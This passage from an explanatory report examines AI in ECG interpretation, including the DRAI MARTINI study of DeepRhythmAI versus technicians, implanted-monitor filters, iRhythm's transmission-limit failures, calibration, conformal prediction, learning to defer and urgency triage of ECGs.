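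PRECISE-ECG can't establish that AI can safely clear normal ECGs, because a specialist reads every ECG in both groups. It could measure how often a specialist working alone calls an abnormal ECG normal, which neither the Utrecht nor the Minas Gerais study did. If 5% of the ECGs that specialists label normal were actually abnormal, a network with 95% precision would compare much better with them than with a reader assumed to be perfect, provided that its errors were no more serious than theirs.

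The trial is probably too small to settle even that comparison. If the ECGs are split equally and half are normal, each group will have about 180 normal labels. Nine of those labels would be wrong at 95% precision and about five at 97%, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Major abnormalities labelled normal would be rarer still, with about two expected in each group if they made up 1% of normal labels.

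## Can AI replace the technician who scans days of recording?

Two weeks of ambulatory ECG recording contain about 1.4 million heartbeats, and doctors already leave most of the recording unread. Software first marks possible rhythm disturbances. A technician then scans the recording, corrects the software's labels and picks episodes for the report. The doctor who signs the report reviews only those episodes. If AI took over the technician's job, nobody would look at the rest of the recording.

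### The DRAI MARTINI study

*Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* (Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues, 2025) reports the DRAI MARTINI study, which compared technicians with DeepRhythmAI, a set of neural networks from the Polish company Medicalgorithmics, on recordings from 14,606 US patients. The patients had worn a two-lead recorder for an average of 14 days between 2016 and 2019, most often because of palpitations, fainting, dizziness or suspected atrial fibrillation.

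The 167 technicians read the recordings as part of their ordinary paid work, using older software that grouped beats by shape. They reviewed each recording in full and checked every event the software had marked, the fastest and slowest heart rates, and any moment when the patient had reported a symptom. The researchers later ran DeepRhythmAI on the same raw recordings, none of which its developers had used to train it.

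Rereading all 211,010 days of ECG was impractical, so the researchers took a sample. For each type of arrhythmia, a program searched recordings in random order for episodes reported by the AI, the technician or both. It cut out 34-second strips, taking at most one from each patient for each arrhythmia and method (AI or technician). The search stopped at 500 strips for each critical arrhythmia and 250 for each less serious one, or when no recordings were left. Seventeen panels of three doctors, mostly cardiologists, then labelled every beat in the 5,235 strips without knowing what the AI or the technicians had reported.

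The study counted five findings as critical arrhythmias:

- atrial fibrillation lasting at least 30 seconds
- supraventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts above the ventricles, lasting at least 30 seconds
- ventricular tachycardia of at least 120 beats a minute, lasting at least 10 seconds
- a pause of at least 3.5 seconds
- third-degree AV block of any duration

A diagnosis counted as missed if either the AI or the technicians overlooked every episode of an arrhythmia in a recording while the other found at least one. This measure makes sense because one clear episode is often enough for a diagnosis. The AI's sensitivity was 98.6%, compared with 80.3% for the technicians. The AI missed a critical arrhythmia in 3.2 per 1,000 patients, compared with 44.3 per 1,000 for the technicians.

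The AI's advantage grew with the length of the recording. Technicians were about eight times as likely as the AI to miss a diagnosis in recordings of one or two days, and about 18 times as likely in those of eight days or more. Johnson and colleagues suggest time pressure, information overload and the limits of the older software as possible reasons.

The AI also raised more false alarms. Its PPV for critical arrhythmias was 71.3%, against 82.7% for the technicians. For ventricular tachycardia, the figures were 27.2% and 67.7%, so nearly three in four of the AI's alarms for this rhythm were false.

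### What the extra diagnoses cost

If 1,000 patients each wore a recorder for 14 days, the AI would miss about 41 fewer diagnoses than the technicians but raise about 98 more false alarms (168 against 70). The AI raised 12 false alarms per 1,000 days of recording and the technicians raised five. The totals for 1,000 patients are rough because the published rates have very wide ranges. The false alarm rates leave out cases in which one critical arrhythmia was mistaken for another, but the missed diagnoses include them. Without those cases, the AI would miss about 37 fewer diagnoses than the technicians.

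Each extra diagnosis would therefore come with two or three false alarms for the doctor to reject. In *Implantable cardiac monitors*, Bisignani, Cheung and colleagues (2024) timed two physicians, who took about two minutes for each short recording from an implanted device. At that pace, 98 false alarms would take about three hours, probably far less time than technicians need to scan 14,000 days of ECG. But a doctor's time costs more, and the 98 false alarms are only those for critical arrhythmias. For second-degree AV block, in which some impulses fail to reach the ventricles, the AI's PPV was 42% and the technicians' was 78%.

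The value of the extra diagnoses depends on which arrhythmias they are, which we can estimate from the published accuracy figures. If a share *p* of patients has an arrhythmia, and the AI detects it in a share *s* of those patients and raises a false alarm in a share *f* of the others, its PPV is *sp*/(*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). For ventricular tachycardia, *s* is 98%, *f* is 1.8% and the PPV is 27.2%, so *p* must be about 0.7%. The table gives the expected numbers per 1,000 patients for all five arrhythmias, calculated in the same way.

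| Arrhythmia | Patients who have it | Missed by technicians | Missed by AI | False alarms, technicians | False alarms, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | 127 | 12 | 1 | 14 | 27 |
| Supraventricular tachycardia | 60 | 22 | 2 | 18 | 24 |
| Long pause | 30 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 16 |
| Third-degree AV block | 8 | 4 | Under 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Ventricular tachycardia | 7 | 2 | Under 1 | 2 | 18 |

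(The table counts patients, not episodes, so its false alarms add up to fewer than the totals above.)

Nearly half of the technicians' missed diagnoses were supraventricular tachycardia, which is usually less dangerous than the last three conditions in the table. Those three account for about 12 of the 46. To find nearly all of those 12 patients, the AI would raise about 36 more false alarms for the same conditions. That still seems worthwhile, since a doctor can reject a false alarm in minutes and a missed ventricular tachycardia can be fatal. It would be less worthwhile if doctors got so used to false alarms for ventricular tachycardia that they began to dismiss correct ones.

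A service could also have technicians check only the episodes the AI flags instead of scanning whole recordings. They could remove many of the false alarms before the doctor saw them, but they might also reject some real arrhythmias. DRAI MARTINI did not test this arrangement.

### How far to trust the comparison

The study could count an arrhythmia only if the AI or the technician found it, so it left out any that both missed. The researchers acknowledge this and argue that including such cases would lower both sensitivities without changing which was better. They are right about the ranking, but a service that stops using technicians also needs to know how many patients with arrhythmias the AI would miss.

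Together, the AI and the technicians found roughly 230 critical diagnoses per 1,000 patients. If both had overlooked another 12, or about 5% more, the AI would have missed 15 per 1,000 instead of three, and its sensitivity would be about 94%. The technicians' sensitivity would fall to about 77%. They probably both missed some diagnoses, since a brief episode in a noisy stretch of recording is hard for anyone to detect. Cardiologists would have to read a random sample of complete recordings to measure how many.

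The technicians' results also depended on their software, and they might have missed far fewer events with a better program marking them. The study is therefore stronger evidence for replacing the older software than for removing the technician. Unlike the AI, however, the technicians had the advantage of knowing each patient's age, sex and reason for monitoring.

Medicalgorithmics made both the AI and the recorder, and its current and former employees wrote the program that selected the strips. Lund University discloses that the lead author has received consulting fees from the company. The panels' blinding limits how much these ties could have affected the results, and the study's steering group met without company employees. A more practical concern is that the AI may not do as well on recordings from other devices. In May 2025 the FDA extended DeepRhythmAI's clearance to single-lead patches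 after the company tested it on its own database. DRAI MARTINI used only two-lead recordings, so its results may not apply to those patches.

Johnson and colleagues conclude that AI-only analysis is safe, partly because it exceeds two benchmarks used for a blood test that rules out heart problems, a negative predictive value (NPV) of 99% and a positive predictive value (PPV) of 70%. Passing these benchmarks is weak evidence of safety, because the technicians also passed both, with an NPV of 99.1% and a PPV of 82.7%, even though they missed a diagnosis in 44 of every 1,000 patients.

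No doctor treated a patient based on the AI's report, and no prospective trial of AI-only reporting appears to have been published. *Deep Neural Networks for Automatic Atrial Fibrillation Detection Using Long-Term Ambulatory Electrocardiography* (Sedha, Lipponen and colleagues, 2026), a newer Finnish study, is also retrospective.

The clearance doesn't settle whether a service may drop the technician. It describes DeepRhythmAI as software for applications that let qualified professionals "review and confirm" its results. A doctor who checks every flagged episode might satisfy that wording, but the clearance doesn't specify whether anyone must review the days in which the software found nothing. It also excludes use in ECG alarm devices, so a hospital could not rely on the software to alert staff when a patient's heart stops.

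### Filters for implanted monitors

Some clinics already use AI to hide recordings from their staff. An implantable cardiac monitor sits under the skin, stores a short ECG whenever it detects a possible arrhythmia, and sends it to the clinic. Manufacturers make these monitors very sensitive, and in some patient registries up to 80% of detections are false.

Bisignani and colleagues tested SmartECG, a filter made by Biotronik, on 61,517 recordings from 368 patients. The filter labelled 42.8% of them false detections. Staff at five hospitals took an average of 34 seconds to review a recording, so skipping the recordings it labelled false would cut the daily review for 100 patients from 23 minutes to about 13. This saving was calculated, since nobody in the study skipped the filtered recordings. Review speeds ranged from 27 to 150 recordings an hour. Biotronik employees were among the authors.

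A board of three physicians reviewed a sample of 2,000 recordings and found 708 real arrhythmias. The filter had rejected 15 of them, or 2.1%. Adjusting for how often each type of arrhythmia occurs raises the figure to 2.6%. Neither figure includes arrhythmias that the implant failed to record.

Twelve of the 15 affected patients had another recording of the same arrhythmia that the filter accepted, either earlier or within three days. A clinic would probably still diagnose recurrent atrial fibrillation in such patients. Repeat recordings offer less protection when the arrhythmia is rare, such as a single long pause that explains a faint. Fainting or near-fainting was the reason for the implant in 42% of the patients, and the filter removed 86% of all pause recordings. It rejected none of the 85 real pauses in the sample, but by the rule of three, it could still be rejecting up to about 3.5%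 of real pauses.

Medtronic's AccuRhythm AI hides pause and atrial fibrillation recordings that it classifies as false, according to *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow*, which analysed data from 140 US clinics between 2022 and 2024. This is close to clearing, since the software determines which recordings staff need not see. But it hides only individual recordings, and staff still review the others from the same patient. DRAI MARTINI's proposal goes further, because nobody would check any part of a patient's recording if the AI found nothing.

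### Screening for atrial fibrillation

Screening programmes look for atrial fibrillation in people without symptoms, most of whom would otherwise have no long recording. *Active Monitoring for AtriaL FIbrillation (AMALFI)* (Wijesurendra, Pessoa-Amorim and colleagues, 2025) randomised 5,040 older people in England to usual care or to a patch sent by post. Participants wore the patch for 14 days and posted it back to its maker, iRhythm. A neural network analysed the recording, and the company's technicians reviewed the possible arrhythmias it found. The research team sent the results to the participants' family doctors without reviewing the ECGs itself.

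Missing an arrhythmia does less harm in screening than in a patient who has fainted. Wijesurendra and colleagues review two trials of anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots, in people whose implanted devices had detected short episodes of atrial fibrillation. The drugs cut strokes by about 35% but raised major bleeding by a similar proportion, and the researchers call the net benefit borderline. About 1% of these people had a stroke each year. If a screening programme missed 1,000 people like them, about three or four preventable strokes would occur in a year, though some people would also avoid a major bleed.

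Ordinary care finds some of the missed cases later. In an earlier British trial of handheld recorders, REHEARSE-AF, 3.8% of the screened group and 1.0% of the control group had been newly diagnosed with atrial fibrillation after a year. After about four years, the totals had risen to 43 and 31 people, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

AMALFI can show whether screening leads to more diagnoses than usual care, but not how many episodes the network missed, because the technicians reviewed only what the network had flagged.

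### When the recording never reaches a reader

A monitoring service can also fail by reporting arrhythmias late, even if it reads every heartbeat correctly. FDA's *iRhythm Technologies, Inc* (2023), a warning letter to the company, describes this problem in the Zio AT, a patch that sends suspected arrhythmias to a monitoring centre while the patient is wearing it. The patch could send only 100 patient-triggered events and 500 automatically detected ones. After that it stopped transmitting, and the doctor received later events only in the final report.

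The instructions did not tell doctors about the limit. Reports showed a small alert when a device was near or at the limit, with no explanation of what it meant or what to do. Patients received no warning. False detections presumably counted towards the limit of 500 too, in which case a more sensitive algorithm could have made the device stop transmitting sooner.

An earlier FDA inspection report (2022) lists 28 complaints that iRhythm had received since June 2019 about episodes serious enough to require a call to the doctor that went unreported during monitoring because of the limit. One patient lost consciousness during 32 minutes of ventricular tachycardia, and the doctor learned of it a week later. Another patient died after ventricular fibrillation. The doctor had asked for immediate notification of such events but heard about this one eight days later. The inspectors called the device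 a contributing factor in that death, though neither document shows that an earlier call would have saved the patient. A second patient died after complete heart block that also went unreported.

Some recordings reached iRhythm's servers, but staff could not read them because the patient's registration was incomplete. In several cases the missing details were about billing or insurance. iRhythm argued that the transmission limit was a design limitation and that Medicare's billing rules required the registration details. The FDA replied that a device cannot serve its purpose if nobody can analyse or report its data.

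The FDA also objected to how iRhythm marketed the Zio AT. The agency had cleared the device for long-term monitoring of patients who did not need real-time alerts, but the company had promoted it for high-risk patients and "near real-time monitoring". The device stayed on the market, and in October 2024 the FDA cleared earlier changes to its design, according to MedTech Dive.

Technicians did not prevent these failures, because they could review only the data that reached them. An accuracy study such as DRAI MARTINI would not reveal them either, since it starts with recordings that have already arrived. With or without technicians, a monitoring service needs a separate alarm for when a patient's data stops arriving, and someone responsible for responding to it.

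## How can a model tell which ECGs to hand over?

If a neural network's scores are accurate probabilities, a service can decide whether to clear an ECG without review by weighing the expected harm of a miss against the time a review would take.

### A cut-off based on costs

Suppose an ECG has a probability *p* of showing an important abnormality. Let *M* be the harm from missing it and *R* the burden of a cardiologist's review, measured in the same units. The expected harm from clearing the ECG without review is *pM*. The burden of reviewing it is *R*, assuming that the cardiologist misses nothing. Clearing is better only if *pM* < *R*, or *p* < *R*/*M*. If a miss is as bad as 500 reviews, the service should clear only ECGs with a probability below 1/500, or 0.2%.

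Cardiologists miss some abnormalities, which makes a review less valuable. If they detect a share *d* of abnormalities, a review still leaves an expected loss of *p*(1 − *d*)*M*, and the cut-off becomes *R*/(*dM*). With *d* at 75%, the cut-off rises from 0.2% to 0.27%. The choice of 500 for *M*/*R* matters much more, and it is a judgement about how much harm a miss does and what else the cardiologists could do with their time.

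Some misses are also far worse than others. Suppose a service would accept 5,000 extra reviews to avoid missing one heart attack, but only five to avoid missing one minor ST change. If an ECG has a 0.01% chance of the first and a 4% chance of the second, avoiding the risk of a miss is worth 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 reviews. That is less than the one review it would take, so the service should clear the ECG. If the chance of a heart attack were 0.03%, the total would be 1.7 and a cardiologist should read it. A single score for "normal" can't separate these two cases.

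The 95% precision target in Minas Gerais controls only the average error rate, whereas the cost rule applies to each ECG separately. A service could meet the target while clearing some ECGs with a 20% chance of being abnormal, as long as most of the others were safe.

### Checking the probabilities

The rule works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about two in every 1,000 ECGs with a predicted probability of 0.2% have the abnormality. Neural networks are often badly calibrated. *Quantifying deep neural network uncertainty for atrial fibrillation detection with limited labels* points out that a physician might say "I don't know" about a noisy recording, while a network would still give a confident prediction.

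To check calibration, researchers group test ECGs by predicted probability and compare each group's average prediction with the share of its ECGs that had the abnormality. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two, weighted by group size. In *Enhancing Multi-Label Thoracic Disease Diagnosis with Deep Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), a study of chest X-rays, the ECE was 0.76 for one method and 0.07 for another. The first figure is so high that it may reflect a fault in that trial. But even 0.07, or seven percentage points, is 35 times a cut-off of 0.2%.

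A low ECE can also hide a serious problem. Suppose a model gives half of all ECGs a probability of 0.2% when the true figure is 1%. The service would miss five times as many abnormalities as it expected in that group, but the mistake would add only 0.004 to the ECE. The service therefore has to check the ECGs near the cut-off separately. By the rule of three, it would have to find no abnormality in 1,500 such ECGs to show that the true rate is below 0.2%.

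Calibration can also fail when a model moves to another hospital. Suppose 10% of ECGs have an important abnormality at the hospital where the developers calibrated the model, and 30% do at the new one. If the abnormalities look the same in both places, the odds of an abnormality rise for every ECG by a factor of (0.3/0.7)/(0.1/0.9), or about 3.9. An ECG scored at 0.2% would then have a true probability of nearly 0.8%. The new hospital can correct this by fitting a curve that converts the model's scores into the rates of abnormality it observes in its own patients.

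### Handing over more to get fewer errors

A model's coverage is the share of recordings on which it decides. Its error rate among decided cases is the share of those decisions that are wrong. The invented example below shows what happens to 1,000 ECGs when a service hands over the most uncertain ones first.

| ECGs handed over | Coverage | Errors among decided ECGs | Error rate among decided ECGs |
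|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50 | 5% |
| 100 | 90% | 27 | 3% |
| 300 | 70% | 7 | 1% |
| 500 | 50% | 2 | 0.4% |

Handing over the first 100 ECGs removes 23 errors, while going from 300 to 500 removes only five. The model made the remaining two errors with high confidence.

Real models show the same early gain. In *A Simple Probabilistic Model for Uncertainty Estimation*, Kuvaev and Khudorozhkov (2018) tested a network that detects atrial fibrillation in single-lead recordings. Setting aside the 10% of recordings with the least certain predictions cut its errors from 58 to 16. The validation set had at most about 1,700 recordings, so roughly one in four of those set aside had been misclassified. The researchers had already removed recordings that experts found too noisy to classify, which made the task easier.

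Sorting 12-lead ECGs into nine categories is harder. *A Deep Bayesian Neural Network for Cardiac Arrhythmia Classification with Rejection* (Zhang, Di and colleagues, 2022) reports an average F1 score of 0.66 when the network classified every ECG and 0.87 when it classified only the 45% with the most certain predictions. Even then, precision was below 90% for five of the nine categories, so handing over more than half of the ECGs did not make the rest safe to leave unread.

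Any model can look more accurate by deciding fewer cases, so a fair comparison requires both methods to decide the same share of recordings. In their defibrillator study, Lim and colleagues made each rival method abstain on exactly as many recordings as their own. *Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases* points out that unreadable ECGs should be counted too.

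### Measuring uncertainty

The simplest measure of uncertainty is the model's score, with values near 0 or 1 counting as certain. Because a score near 0 or 1 can still be wrong, researchers often compare several predictions for the same ECG.

Monte Carlo dropout produces several predictions for the same ECG by running one network many times, with a different random part switched off each time. Zhang and colleagues used 50 runs. An ensemble uses several networks trained separately, often from different random starting points. In both methods, disagreement between the predictions is a sign of uncertainty.

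Averaging the predictions from separate runs can hide disagreement between them. Suppose every run gives one ECG a probability of 0.5, while half the runs give another ECG 0.05 and half give it 0.95. Both average 0.5. Researchers measure the disagreement using entropy, *h*(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), which is highest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. They subtract the average entropy of the separate predictions from the entropy of the average prediction, which gives 0 for the first ECG and about 0.49 for the second.

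In theory, the two ECGs call for different responses. The first may be noisy or borderline, so a technician could record it again. The second may be unlike anything in the training data, so a specialist should see it. In practice, the distinction can be unclear. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.79 between the two kinds of uncertainty.

Ensembles may be the better of the two methods. *Enhancing Electrocardiography Data Classification Confidence* (Nnyaba, Collins and colleagues, 2024) cites a comparison of five methods on ECGs in which ensembles gave the more robust estimates. Lim and colleagues used a variant that needs less computation. One network classifies the recording as "shock" or "no shock", and a second network, trained to favour that same answer, checks it. If the second network still gives a different answer, the device makes no decision. This left only 1.1% to 1.5%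 of recordings undecided at the milder of two levels of interference from chest compressions.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of plausible labels, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the true one. *Hierarchical Conformal Classification* (2025) describes the standard version, split conformal prediction. A service could use it to hand over ECGs as follows:

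1. Train the model and then leave it unchanged. Collect *n* other ECGs with trusted labels, called the calibration set.
2. For each calibration ECG, calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true label. A high result means the model did badly.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate, α. Sort the *n* results from lowest to highest and take the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it *q*.
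4. For a new ECG, put a label in the set if 1 minus its probability is no more than *q*.
5. If the set contains exactly one label, accept it. Otherwise, hand over the ECG.

With 999 calibration ECGs and an α of 10%, *q* is the 900th result. If *q* is 0.7, every label with a probability of at least 0.3 is included in the set. An ECG that is 95% likely to be normal gets only the label "normal". One that is 60% likely to be normal gets both "normal" and "abnormal", so it goes to a reader.

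The guarantee is that the set will contain the true label with a probability of at least 1 − α. It holds however poor the model is, provided that new ECGs come from the same mix of patients and recordings as the calibration set. (Papers on conformal prediction call this probability "coverage", which is different from the share of cases decided.)

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a set that contains both possible labels always counts as correct. In *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026), close to 90% of the sets contained the true outcome, but 72.7% contained both outcomes. Nearly all of the roughly 10% that were wrong must therefore have been among the 27.3% with a single outcome, which implies that more than a third of those single-outcome sets were wrong.

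The guarantee is also an average over all patients. If 5% of ECGs show a heart attack, a method with a 10% error target could miss all of them and still meet the target. Class-conditional conformal prediction fixes this by calculating a separate *q* for each label, but it needs enough examples of each. To guarantee that the sets leave out at most 1% of heart attacks, it needs at least 99 heart attacks in the calibration set. With fewer, it can never rule out a heart attack. Groups such as children or people with pacemakers could also have their own calibration sets. A guarantee for each patient is often infeasible, according to *ConformalHDC* (2026).

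The method can also fall short of its target because of an unlucky calibration set, as *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) explains. With a 90% target and 100 calibration ECGs, the true figure at a particular hospital would usually be between about 84% and 95%. With 1,000 ECGs, it would usually be between 88% and 92%.

In *Conformal Prediction Improves Acute Myocardial Infarction Identification From 12-Lead ECGs*, Dzikowicz, Garcia and colleagues (2025) tested three variants for identifying heart attacks. They used PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,799 ECGs with expert labels, and aimed for an error rate below 10%. The table gives the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random ECG with a heart attack above a random ECG without one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

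| Method | Share of ECGs decided | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 100% | 0.923 |
| Split conformal | 84.8% | 0.932 |
| Class-conditional conformal | 86.7% | 0.943 |
| Learn-then-test | 77.3% | 0.861 |

The first two conformal variants ranked ECGs slightly better than the plain model, but only after setting aside the hardest 13% to 15%. The plain model might have done as well if it had skipped its least certain cases. Learn-then-test handed over the most ECGs and ranked the rest worst. It may still have met its error target, since a method can achieve a low error rate and still rank cases poorly, as shown in work that *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) cites. The ECG study's abstract does not give the error rates among decided cases, and a 10% target would be far too loose for clearing ECGs.

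### Would the reader do any better?

All these methods hand over an ECG when the model is uncertain, even if the reader would be no more reliable. Learning to defer also takes the reader's errors into account. A second model, called the rejector, estimates whether the first model or the reader is more likely to be right, and hands over the ECG only if the expected gain is large enough to justify a review. Cardiologists often disagree on minor ischaemic changes, so the rejector might leave such an ECG to the first model when a confidence cut-off would have sent it to a reader.

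No test of learning to defer on ECGs appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. The closest evidence comes from chest X-rays. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used 324 images that radiologists had read both with and without AI help. The AI alone was right on 92.0% of labels and the radiologists alone on 91.9%. Classic learning to defer was right on 92.0%, no better than the AI alone.

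Adding a third option, in which the radiologist sees the AI's suggestion, raised accuracy to 97.5%, with 38% of cases going to a radiologist. The rejector, the model that decides who reads each case, did equally well when it was given only the condition. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from learning who is better at each condition, and a hospital could write that down as a list. The researchers had to pool the radiologists into one average reader because no individual had read enough of the images.

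Most other studies simulate the reader. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), the simulated reader's accuracy depended only on whether the X-ray showed a support device. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) criticises such simulations as too simple, because real people's errors depend on the difficulty of the case. People's accuracy also varies over time, and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) simulates a reader whose accuracy changes over a five-day week.

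ECG archives are poorly suited to this method because they usually hold only the doctor's final report. If that report also serves as the correct answer, the doctor appears never to make a mistake. A proper test would need independent readings from the doctors who would receive the ECGs and a separate reference standard.

### Confident errors

Uncertainty measures are least reliable on ECGs unlike those in the training data. A network trained on ten diagnoses has no output for an eleventh, so it may confidently choose one of the ten. However, when a cardiologist reviewed the 30 errors with the lowest uncertainty in Zhang and colleagues' study, most were due to disputed or incomplete labels rather than mistakes by the model. The most uncertain errors were mainly due to noise.

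A separate detector can look for unfamiliar ECGs before the diagnostic model runs. One type, an autoencoder, learns to compress familiar recordings and rebuild them, and a badly rebuilt ECG counts as unfamiliar. Another, Deep SVDD, learns to place familiar recordings close to a central point and measures how far a new one is from that point.

Ibrahim, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Remote ECG Monitoring under Energy Constraints*, compared five such detectors with dropout and ensembles. They removed one group of diseases at a time from the PTB-XL training data and measured how well each method flagged the missing group in new ECGs. In a separate test, they assessed the five detectors on noise, using single-lead recordings from daily life.

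| What the detector had to flag | AUC, worst to best method |
|---|---|
| Excessive noise | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Thickened heart muscle | 0.69 to 0.81 |
| Conduction faults | 0.65 to 0.77 |
| ST and T wave changes | 0.61 to 0.74 |
| Heart attacks | 0.58 to 0.71 |

These detectors are good at finding noise but poor at finding unfamiliar disease. If a detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.99 means it could catch 90% of noisy recordings while handing over about 2% of clean ones. With an AUC of 0.71, it would have to hand over about 70% of familiar ECGs to catch 90% of the unfamiliar heart attacks.

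Ibrahim and colleagues also tested a system in which a Deep SVDD detector screened each ECG before a classifier read it. The combined system made 15 to 19 percentage points more correct decisions than the classifier alone. But when heart attacks were the unfamiliar disease, it was right only 63% of the time, and the researchers had chosen the best cut-off after seeing the test results. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) notes that most studies test detectors in isolation, without measuring their effect on the final predictions.

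Results also vary with the disease. *Trustworthy diagnosis of Electrocardiography signals based on out-of-distribution detection* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a detector on types of heartbeat missing from its training data. Its AUC was 0.97 and 0.85 on two tasks but 0.70 on a third, where the unfamiliar beats were early beats from the atria. Doctors recognise these largely by their timing, which the study's 260-millisecond snippets could barely show. On that task, the network's ordinary confidence score had an AUC of 0.14, so the network was usually more confident about the unfamiliar beats than the familiar ones. The researchers tuned their detector on test data that included the unfamiliar beats, which a hospital could not do.

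An ECG recorded with swapped electrodes can still look clean. Swapping the two arm electrodes, for example, turns one lead upside down. Neither study tested its detectors on swapped electrodes, but software can check directly for the patterns that known swaps produce. It can also read from the file which type of recorder was used and hand over every ECG from a type that was not in the training data. These rules, and clinical rules that override the AI model for certain patients, don't depend on the model detecting when its own reading may be unreliable.

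New populations are harder to guard against, because each ECG may look ordinary while the link between scores and disease has changed. Conformal prediction does not protect against this change. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), a study of kidney disease, four of five models met a 90% target for how often their prediction sets contained the true answer in patients from the original source. In patients from another source, all five models' sets contained it less than 25% of the time. *Making Conformal Predictors Robust in Healthcare Settings* (2026) found a similar, milder problem with recordings of brain activity. Giving more weight to calibration cases that resembled the new patient improved the result by up to 20%.

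A hospital can recalibrate a model on its own ECGs, but only after cardiologists have labelled enough of them. That sample must include randomly chosen ECGs that the model scored as safe, because cardiologists who read only the uncertain ones would never find the model's confident errors. The hospital would have to keep sampling this way after launch.

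## Which ECGs should go to a specialist, and how fast?

A model's uncertainty is a poor guide to urgency. An ECG that is too noisy to classify may need only new electrodes, while one that the model confidently labels ventricular tachycardia needs a doctor at once. Urgency depends on how much harm each minute of delay could do and whether anyone could act on the result. The first alert should often go to the bedside team rather than a cardiologist, because a patient in a dangerous rhythm needs that team before anyone studies the tracing.

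### Cases and urgencies

In the last column of the table, "judgement" means the urgency is based on how dangerous the condition is. No study appears to have compared faster with slower review for these conditions.

| Case | Who should see it, and when | Reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of a STEMI or another blocked artery | Emergency doctor within 10 minutes, then the on-call cardiologist | Heart muscle dies while the artery is blocked | Guidelines for the 10 minutes; one randomised trial and many retrospective studies for AI alarms |
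| Ventricular tachycardia, extreme heart rates, long pauses | Bedside team at once, cardiologist by phone | The patient may collapse within minutes | Judgement; studies show that AI detects most cases but raises many false alarms |
| High-grade AV block | Bedside team at once if the patient is faint or the pulse very slow, otherwise a cardiologist within the hour | The heart may pause, and the patient may need a pacemaker | Judgement; studies show that software misses some cases |
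| Very long QT interval | Cardiologist the same day, or within the hour after a faint or before a drug that lengthens it further | It can lead to a dangerous rhythm, and doctors can often stop the cause | Judgement; studies show that software and doctors both miss it |
| Pacemaker rhythm | Cardiologist the same day, or at once with symptoms | Pacing distorts the waves, so the usual criteria don't apply | Judgement; AI tests include very few such ECGs |
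| New change from an earlier ECG | Doctor within 10 minutes if there are symptoms, otherwise a cardiologist the same day | New abnormalities are more worrying than old ones | Judgement; one study shows that old ECGs affect decisions |
| Poor signal | Technician repeats it at once; a specialist sees it if the repeat also fails | Interference can hide disease or imitate it | Judgement; studies show how common the problem is |
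| Child | Specialist in children's ECGs the same day, or at once after a collapse or faint | Normal limits change with age, and most software learned from adults | Judgement; small studies show disagreement among readers |
| Chest pain, fainting or breathlessness, whatever the label | Doctor at the bedside within 10 minutes | A heart attack can leave the first ECG normal | Guidelines for suspected heart attacks; judgement for the rest |

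When several rows apply, the most urgent one should take priority. A hospital can program most of these rules without AI, because staff can enter the patient's age, symptoms and pacemaker status with the recording.

The case for overriding a reassuring label is strongest in the last row. Meyers, Bracey and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of OMI ECG findings versus STEMI criteria*, explain that international guidelines recommend emergency imaging of the coronary arteries for patients with persistent, highly suspicious symptoms, even if neither the ECG nor the blood test shows a heart attack.

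### What makes an ECG borderline

A borderline ECG has features that occur both in healthy people and in disease. Minor ST and T wave changes, the most common example, can come from a poor blood supply to the heart, but also from drugs, an abnormal potassium level or fast breathing. Early repolarisation, a usually harmless pattern common in young men, raises the start of the ST segment slightly and can look like a STEMI. Tall QRS waves may mean a thickened left ventricle, or just a thin chest wall that brings the electrodes closer to the heart.

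There are too many borderline ECGs to treat them all as urgent. Accorsi, Pitta and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of AI-enhanced tele-ECG response time and diagnosis in acute chest pain*, analysed 22,159 emergency ECGs from Goiânia, Brazil. Cardiologists reported widespread changes in the ST segment or T wave on 4,857 and a STEMI on 202, a ratio of 24 to one. But ignoring subtle changes is also dangerous, because Meyers and colleagues included ST elevation too small to meet the STEMI criteria among the signs of a blocked artery they looked for.

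Symptoms help because they change how likely disease is before anyone reads the ECG. Suppose a certain minor ST change is four times as common in people with a blocked artery as in people without one. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted, ECG-Based Triage of Patients With Chest Pain* (Macherey-Meyer, Meertens and colleagues, 2025) reports a blocked artery in 2.5% of patients at a chest pain unit in Cologne. For such a patient, the ST change would raise the probability to about 9%. For someone at a routine check before surgery, whose starting probability is perhaps one in 2,000, the same change would raise it to only 0.2%. The first patient needs a doctor now and the second can wait, although their ECGs are identical.

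An old recording with the same ST elevation suggests early repolarisation. If there is no old recording, staff can take another ECG after a short wait, because a blocked artery often changes the tracing within minutes or hours. Powerful Medical's *AI-Enhanced Electrocardiogram for Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction* (2026) summarises a study in which the company's network was weak at ruling out a blocked artery from the first ECG but improved with repeat ECGs.

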